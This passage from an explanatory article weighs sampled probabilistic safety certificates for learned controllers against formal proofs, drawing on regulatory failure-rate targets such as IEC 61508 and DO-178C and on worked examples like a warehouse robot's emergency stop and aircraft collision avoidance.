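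For n = 10, a billion cells would leave about 10% undecided and reduce the samples needed only tenfold. At the 1,400 cells per second that Vertovec and colleagues reached on their cart-pole, checking those cells would take eight days, far longer than evaluating the 12 million samples saved. In higher dimensions, a partial proof is therefore useful mainly for showing where the undecided cells are. No published experiment seems to have sampled the undecided cells of a neural certificate, so the thousandfold saving has so far been calculated but not tested.

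### Estimating how much of the domain fails

When a certificate is known to fail somewhere, an engineer may want to measure how large the violating set is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the task of counting the inputs at which a network violates a property. Dividing that count by the total number of inputs gives the violation rate, which for a certificate is the share of the domain where it fails. Engineers can use this rate to compare two failed candidates, whereas a yes-or-no verifier shows only that both fail.

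Their exact method runs a solver twice on each region, once to search for a violating input and once to search for a safe one. If the solver proves that the region has no inputs of one kind, the region's rate is 0 or 1. Otherwise the method halves the region and checks each half the same way. Networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units took more than three hours, and networks with five inputs didn't finish in 24. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem.

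CountingProVe estimates the number of violating inputs without an exact count over the whole domain. It samples some violating inputs, splits the domain so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s such splits, the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, which the method multiplies by 2^s. Each violating input is in the remaining region with probability 2^(−s), so the scaled count is correct on average even if the splits were uneven.

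CountingProVe divides this estimate by 2^0.02 to get a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, the result is still too high with probability below 2^(−0.02), or about 0.986. The smallest of 350 independent results is too high only if all of them are, which has probability below 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but each end can fail separately, so the argument supports only 98.4%.

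For a network with ten inputs, the interval ran from 74.25% to 77.23% and took five hours to compute. On ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs, one interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22% and took four hours. Plain sampling does better on such problems, because a million uniform inputs estimate any violation rate to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the input dimension. The solver is worth using only when violations are too rare for samples to find.

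Other methods also locate the failures. *PREMAP* (2024) builds a set of regions that provably contain only inputs with a given property, so their total volume is a sound lower bound on the volume of all inputs with that property. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) replaces the proofs with statistical tests. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later method of this kind, RF-ProVe, which, like the box search of Clement and colleagues, extracts boxes from randomised decision trees.

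RF-ProVe accepts a box if 1,379 random inputs inside it all have the required property. That number comes from applying the bound for a finished certificate, with ε = 0.005 and β = 0.001, to a single box. On the hardest control task in the study, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target set with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and 0.3% of the boxes' volume lacked the property. PREMAP's regions contained no errors, but its 1,002 regions covered only 79% of the set and took 656 seconds.

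The stated confidence needs two corrections. First, β = 0.001 applies to each box separately. Dividing it among a thousand candidate boxes, so that the confidence covers all of them together, doubles the samples needed per box. Second, RF-ProVe can accept a box without new samples if it already contains 1,379 training inputs of the right kind, but those inputs helped to shape the box, so they are not an independent test of it. The measured error of 0.3% suggests that neither problem mattered much in these tests.

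The guarantee on coverage, the share of the target set that the boxes find, weakens as the state dimension n grows. If every true region is ten grid steps wide on each axis, the theorem guarantees a coverage of 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% for n = 2 and 11% for n = 10. The theorem also requires the number of training inputs to grow exponentially with n. With the five-level trees used in the experiments, it would require 1.4 million training inputs even for two input variables, but the experiments used 20,000. The reported coverage therefore comes from a separate sampled estimate.

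### Bounding the model's error before the proof

When nobody knows the exact equations, engineers can fit a model to data, bound its error statistically, and then prove the certificate for every system within that bound. The proof is the better-developed part. In Li and colleagues' tutorial, a disturbance w stands for everything the model leaves out, and the verifier checks an inequality such as

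V(x(k+1)) ≤ 0.9V(x(k)) + ψ(w)

for every state in the region and every allowed w, where ψ(w) measures the size of w. If ψ(w) is never more than 0.01, a state with V ≤ 1 stays in that set, and V eventually falls to about 0.1 or less. The verifier also has to show that the next state stays inside the checked domain.

If the disturbance has one unknown error per state variable, the verifier searches over 2n variables instead of n. For c/m = 100 and linear bounds, a four-variable system would need 10⁸ cells instead of 10⁴. In continuous time, an error that adds to ẋ doesn't require the extra variables, because its largest effect on V̇ is its size times the length of ∇V.

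For the statistical part, the engineer draws 13,809 fresh states, runs the real system from each, and records the largest difference between the model and the measurement. Finding this maximum is a scenario program with one variable. With β = 10⁻⁶, the error at a new state therefore exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 0.1%. (Measurement noise would need its own allowance.)

The combined claim is that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the certificate's inequality holds for the real system at all states except a set of probability at most 0.1%. Both the 0.1% (ε) and the 10⁻⁶ (β) come from the error measurements, not from the proof.

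The exceptional set can be enough to invalidate the conclusion. In the earlier example, ẋ = −x + x³ + w on |x| ≤ 1, the proof covered every start within 0.945 of the origin for errors of at most 0.1. Suppose no measured error exceeded 0.1, but w is 0.5 for x between 0.499 and 0.501. This interval fills 0.1% of the domain, and inside it ẋ is about 0.125, which pushes the state outwards. Every state that starts between 0.501 and 0.945 moves inwards to 0.501 and stops there.

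A direct test of the certificate on the same 13,809 transitions would give the same ε without a proof. But measuring the model's error gives a bound that doesn't depend on the certificate, so engineers can train a thousand certificates against it without dividing β by a thousand. This works because all the certificates' violating sets lie inside the same exceptional set. If engineers also change the controller, the error bound must cover the new control inputs.

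As with the certificate itself, a Lipschitz constant for the error can remove ε, but the number of transitions needed then grows exponentially with n. A good model reduces that number considerably. A ten-variable system on a unit cube needs about 5.7 million transitions if the error changes so slowly that each state only has to lie within 0.5 of a well-modelled one, and 5.5 × 10¹³ if each state has to lie within 0.1.

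The difficulty is fitting a good enough model. Samari and colleagues write that methods for fitting nonlinear models still have notable limitations, which restricts this approach mainly to linear systems and certain classes of nonlinear ones.

Clement and colleagues proved that a learned model of a race car never leaves the certified set under a fixed backup controller. They then used the certificate as a filter that lets the main controller act if the predicted next state stays in the set and otherwise switches to the backup. Their safety theorem does not bound the model's error, but assumes that the model matches the real closed loop exactly on the certified set. They suggest that a Lipschitz margin could absorb this error, but their proof does not include one.

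In a realistic simulator, the main controller collided in all five runs, the backup controller alone in four, and the filtered controller in none. If the model were exact, the backup controller would have been safe from any certified starting state, so in each of its four collisions either the car started outside the certified set or the simulator differed from the model. For example, the verified model assumes the free corridor has constant width, while real obstacles change it. Five runs without a collision support only ε = 0.45 at β = 0.05. The filtered car also drove around six obstacles on a real track. This is encouraging, but neither the proof nor the number of runs supports a strong claim about the physical car.

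## When a probabilistic certificate is enough and when proof is required

Researchers who sample and researchers who prove mostly agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about how much risk is acceptable when the violating set's location is unknown. Regulators in aviation and other industries set limits on such risks long before neural certificates existed, and they state those limits in different units from a violation level.

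### Three views of an imperfect guarantee

Control theorists who work with randomised algorithms, among them Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore, Fabrizio Dabbene, Mathukumalli Vidyasagar and Marco Campi, argue that worst-case analysis is often intractable and often too conservative. Suppose 100 independent errors act on a machine, each between −0.1 and 0.1 with an average of zero. Their total can reach 10, but by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds 5.4 in size with probability at most 10⁻⁶. A designer who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding that limit can therefore plan for about half the worst-case force.

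That reduction depends on the errors being independent. Cold weather can shift every sensor in the same direction, and an opponent who controls the errors would make them total 10.

Researchers in formal methods put soundness first. Samari and colleagues write that soundness removes the need for costly and possibly unsuccessful validation after design. If a barrier certificate's conditions fail anywhere, even on a tiny set, the certificate proves nothing about trajectories. Kong and colleagues call their sampled guarantees "arbitrarily tight". More samples can make ε as small as desired, but no finite number makes it zero.

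In industries such as nuclear power, engineers often present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs, tests and operating records. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend this graded approach. They argue that reliability claims are never certain, because the assumptions and evidence are open to doubt, and that engineers should express this doubt as a probability too.

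A sampled certificate gives a bound ε on the probability of violation with confidence 1−β, but β covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents the machine in a way that matters, reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the total doubt only from about 1.0001% to 1.0000001%. A proof based on the same equations is subject to the same 1% doubt.

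Littlewood and Strigini treat a proof as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software contains no fault. Testing instead supports the claim that the failure rate is below some positive number. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, an engineer has to guess how much confidence a proof deserves.

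### One scale for testing and proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They rank verifiers on a single scale, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through testing and probabilistic bounds to proof.

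*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, describes levels 6 and 7 as computations that converge to the right probability if they run for long enough. The current estimate may be wrong, because the computation may have missed a region where failures occur. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a bound, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during its operation.

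A sampled certificate seems to belong between these two groups. It gives a bound after a finite number of samples, but the bound can be wrong with probability β. Certified training for a noisy system can reach the upper group even though its conclusion is a probability, because the proof of that probability is sound.

Critics object mainly to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical machines. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. He knows of no engineered system in use with a formal guarantee about its physical behavior.

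Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large to verify.

The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct whenever the temperature stays below 50, and a proof that uses only this limit also holds for the real system. While the machine runs, a monitor can compare its behavior with the model and switch to a cautious backup if they diverge. One commenter on Dickson's essay adds that Dickson attacked proofs of general harmlessness, while the proposals covered narrower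 properties, such as a DNA synthesiser's inability to make certain listed pathogens.

The narrower properties resemble those a barrier certificate expresses. The reply is convincing for a robot with a few state variables and a measured limit on its model error, but much weaker for harms that nobody can write as a set of unsafe states. Sampling would not help with those harms, because a sampled certificate also needs a written specification.

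### The failure rates that regulators use

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of acceptable failure rates. For functions that operate continuously, the table gives the upper end of each range and how much failure-free operation would support it with β = 0.05, assuming a constant failure rate.

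| Requirement | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 machines running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic failure in civil aviation | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

IEC 61508 sets different limits for functions that act only on rare demand, such as a system that shuts down a plant. At SIL 4, the function must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and about 30,000 failure-free demands support that claim with β = 0.05. A sampled trajectory can represent one demand, so failures per trajectory can be compared directly with the limit, and a simulator can often produce 30,000 runs in a day.

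Littlewood and Strigini report that the computer-based protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. The later UK EPR design needed 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that would take about 3 billion failure-free demands at the same β.

### From a probability per sample to a rate per hour

For ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻⁹, a finished certificate must pass at ln(10⁹)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ fresh states without a failure. If each check evaluates a formula, a computer that checks a million states per second finishes in under six hours. Passing this test does not by itself show that the certificate meets the aviation target.

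But a bound of 10⁻⁹ per state gives a much higher bound per hour, because a controller that runs ten times a second passes through 36,000 states in an hour. If those states follow the sampling distribution, the union bound limits the probability of meeting the violating set to 36,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour this way requires ε = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ clean samples, which would take 24 years at the same speed.

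A guarantee on whole trajectories must also be converted to an hourly rate. A guarantee for 100 steps at ten steps a second covers ten seconds, and an hour contains 360 such periods. With the ε of 0.011 from Rickard and colleagues' direct test, the bounds for these periods add up to more than 100%, even if every period starts from the sampled distribution. Sampling complete flights avoids this problem, and a bound of ε on a ten-hour flight then corresponds to an average of ε/10 per hour.

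The true accident rate may be far below these bounds, because many violations may be harmless or belong to a single incident. To claim a lower rate, an engineer needs evidence about what happens inside the violating set, which ε does not provide.

### What testing can establish about very rare failures

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same conversion for ordinary software in 1993. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The system reads its inputs ten times a second, so the failure probability per input must be at most

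10⁻⁹ / (10 × 3,600 × 10) ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Stopping at one failure gives very poor statistical accuracy, so a proper test would take longer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also considered redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that all the evidence combined still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Later writers credited them with a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but in 2011 they denied setting one. The failure rate an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is affordable.

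Predicting a program's reliability from the trend over successive repairs can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these values reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take an expected 10¹⁴ test runs, or 340,000 years at ten runs a second.

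Extrapolating from rounds of training on counterexamples fails for the same reason. If each round halved the violating set, 50 rounds would shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but confirming that trend by random sampling would take about 10¹⁵ times as many states in the last round as in the first.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If the software receives one input a day and a test takes 0.1 seconds, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that checking an output can take longer than producing it. A flight controller reads ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply.

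Computers have become much faster since 1993, and a thousand machines could finish the 24-year calculation above in about nine days. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, fast simulation made very long tests feasible, but the test then becomes the weakest part of the evidence. Engineers have to trust the simulator and the program that labels each run as safe or unsafe. At ε = 10⁻¹⁴, a mistake in either is likely to matter far more than the number of samples.

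### What the standards accept

Developers of aviation software follow a guidance document called DO-178C. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its judgement that methods for predicting reliability from development metrics "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, developers complete a list of reviews, analyses and tests that gets longer as the consequences of failure get worse. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach in the older version, DO-178B. In their paraphrase, regulators demand a very low failure probability, accept that nobody can demonstrate it, and then certify the system by some other, insufficient method.

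DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The analysis must be sound, which rules out a sampled certificate. A branch-and-bound proof could in principle meet this requirement, but the developer would have to justify trusting the verifier, including how it handles rounding, and would still have to test the software on the real hardware.

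IEC 61508 allows more use of statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, and that another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in aircraft, covering systems that assist or work alongside people. One of its objectives is for applicants to give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to build it. These bounds are probabilistic statements like those made with ε and β, so they also depend on the data coming from the operating conditions. In November 2025, EASA released detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for public comment,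 but they are not binding at this stage. A generalisation bound does not remove the 10⁻⁹ requirement for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Four conditions for relying on samples

The arithmetic and the standards suggest when a sampled certificate is good enough as the main evidence for a safety-critical use. Four conditions have to hold:

- Engineers know the operating distribution and draw their samples from it.
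- Nobody chooses inputs in order to cause a failure.
- The expected number of failures across the whole fleet is tolerable.
- A fallback keeps the system safe when the certificate fails.

If any of them fails and the possible harm is severe, the claim needs a proof. If the harm is minor, a weaker sampled guarantee may still be useful.

Even when the distribution is known, a probabilistic certificate is enough only if there is no opponent, because an opponent can concentrate all attempts on the violating set, however small it is. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, for AI systems in general, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

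The opponent can be an optimiser rather than a person. An optimiser that plans a robot's fastest route may choose one through states where a learned certificate wrongly permits a shortcut. Engineers then have to sample the states that the complete system visits with the optimiser running.

The fleet condition is needed because every copy of a network makes the same mistakes. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ per trip and each machine makes ten trips a day. One machine then averages at most one violating trip in about 270 years, but a fleet of 100,000 can average one a day. Repairing one machine leaves the same violating set in all the others.

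A fallback helps most when engineers can prove that it works. Consider a learned controller with a sampled guarantee and a simple backup with a proof. Littlewood and John Rushby developed a model for this arrangement, in which one part of a system is "possibly perfect". The system fails on a demand only if the learned controller fails and the backup is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(learned controller fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

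If the two factors are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the system fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷. Multiplying them is justified because whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the failure probabilities of two tested programs, since both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can establish independence between such programs at very low failure rates. Engineers still have to judge both factors, and one mistaken assumption can make both estimates too optimistic.

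### Ranking candidate controllers

Suppose a team has trained 40 controllers and wants to keep the best one for further work. It simulates each controller from N random starting states and compares the shares of unsafe runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 40 measured rates are within one percentage point of the true rates, with probability at least 99%, if

N ≥ ln(2 × 40/0.01)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 45,000.

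The controller with the lowest measured rate is then at most two percentage points worse than the best of the 40. A million controllers would need only about 96,000 runs each, as long as the team trained them all before drawing the test states.

A mistake here wastes some engineering time and injures nobody, so samples are enough even if the simulator's distribution is only approximately right. Requiring a proof would be a poor choice because it would rule out every controller with even one unsafe start, which in early training is probably all of them. The team still has to test the chosen controller again before relying on it, because the smallest of 40 measured rates tends to be lower than that controller's true rate.

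### A warehouse robot with an emergency stop

An operator might run 200 warehouse robots, each making 1,000 trips a day under a learned controller, with a simple monitor that brakes if anything comes too close. The operator wants the learned controller to have a violation probability of at most ε = 10⁻⁵ per trip, with β = 10⁻⁶, which takes about 1.4 million trips without a violation. The fleet makes that many in a week, so engineers can sample actual operation. However, the trips of two robots that meet in the same aisle are not independent samples, and a new shelf layout changes the distribution.

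The emergency stop has only two state variables, the gap d to an obstacle and the robot's speed v, so engineers can prove it by hand. Suppose the brakes always slow the robot by at least a, and let

B = v²/(2a) − d.

If the actual deceleration is a′ ≥ a, then v falls at the rate a′ and d falls at the rate v, so

Ḃ = −va′/a + v = v(1 − a′/a) ≤ 0.

B is positive whenever the gap is negative, so a robot that starts braking with B ≤ 0 stops before it touches a stationary obstacle. At 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the monitor has to act when the gap is 1.2 m. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it has to act when the gap is about 3 m.

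This proof depends on the value of a, which a wet floor can reduce. Suppose engineers estimate a 0.1% chance that the stop is imperfect for a reason like this. The bound on the probability that both protections fail is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per trip, or one trip in 500 days for the fleet.

However, 500 days is an average over two different cases. There is a 99.9% probability that the stop works and the fleet never has an unprotected trip, and a 0.1% probability that the stop has a flaw that leaves up to two trips a day unprotected. Engineers can reduce the probability of a flaw by measuring the braking distance on each type of floor, which is much easier than reducing ε tenfold for the learned controller.

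The four conditions hold for this robot as long as nobody tampers with it and the distribution stays the same. Sampled evidence is enough for the learned controller because the stop does not rely on it. Without the stop, a violation could injure someone, and a bound of two violating trips a day would be unacceptable.

### Collision avoidance against an opponent

An aircraft may have to avoid another whose pilot is trying to hit it. Engineers could sample a million recorded encounters, but a hostile pilot would not fly like the pilots in the recordings. If the violating set has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under ordinary traffic, an attacker who chose approaches at random from that traffic would need about a billion attempts on average. But an attacker with a copy of the network can search for violations on a computer, using the same methods that engineers use in training, and then fly an approach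 that works.

When an aircraft must avoid colliding with an opponent, the distribution is unknown, the opponent chooses the inputs, and the aircraft can't stop in flight. A collision would also be catastrophic, so the safety claim needs a proof that covers every move the opponent can make.

Such a proof does not always increase the state dimension. For two aircraft at the same altitude with constant speeds, three variables are enough, two for the relative position and one, ψ, for the relative heading. The opponent turns at an unknown rate w between −W and W. Because w affects only how fast ψ changes, it contributes (∂B/∂ψ)·w to Ḃ, which is at most |∂B/∂ψ|·W. The verifier checks the barrier condition with this upper bound in place of the term containing w. The proof then covers every sequence of turns within the limit, including any that the opponent plans in advance.

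Proof is feasible for three variables, since Vertovec and colleagues certified a three-variable aircraft barrier in 25 seconds. Their obstacle was fixed, so certifying against a moving opponent would probably take longer. Lin and Bansal's version with three aircraft avoiding each other has nine variables, beyond the range of the proofs described so far. Certifying each pair separately is not enough, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another.

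A proof covers only the attacks its model allows. An opponent who turns faster than the assumed limit W, or feeds false positions to the sensors, violates the proof's assumptions. Engineers can raise W and include sensor error in the model, but this makes the proof harder and may leave no valid certificate.

### Does demanding proof leave only toy models?

Always requiring proof could make real systems less safe. Li and colleagues' twelve-variable quadrotor has a million successful simulated flights but no completed proof. A regulator who accepted only proofs would ground the drone or encourage its builder to verify a model with fewer variables, and that proof might be less informative about the real drone than the simulated flights. Builders might also keep using older controllers that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

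*Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, argued in the early 1990s that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it, with few interacting parts. Instead of trying to verify a finished controller with twelve variables, engineers can build the system so that its safety depends on a small component they can prove correct, such as an emergency stop.

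The co-author's reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI describes the black-box simplex architecture, a version for more complicated machines. An advanced controller runs the machine while a verifier checks, at each moment, that a simpler baseline controller could still recover from the state the machine is about to enter. The check covers a short period of at least two time steps. This approach requires establishing that the baseline controller can recover, but not proving that the advanced controller is safe for all time.

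This works well for machines that can stop or slow down. A tumbling quadrotor has no simple safe state, and a recovery controller for it needs most of its twelve state variables. Engineers can restrict the quadrotor to gentle manoeuvres, where a simpler model with a proven error bound may be enough, but this sacrifices some of the performance that made the learned controller attractive.

When even that is impossible, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 advice still applies. Society can refuse to deploy the system, or set a less demanding requirement and openly treat the decision as one about acceptable risk. A drone that inspects bridges away from people could reasonably fly on the evidence of a million simulated flights if the area below it is closed. The same evidence would not justify flying it over a crowd, even if no proof were possible, because being unable to prove the drone safe does not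 make it less likely to fall.
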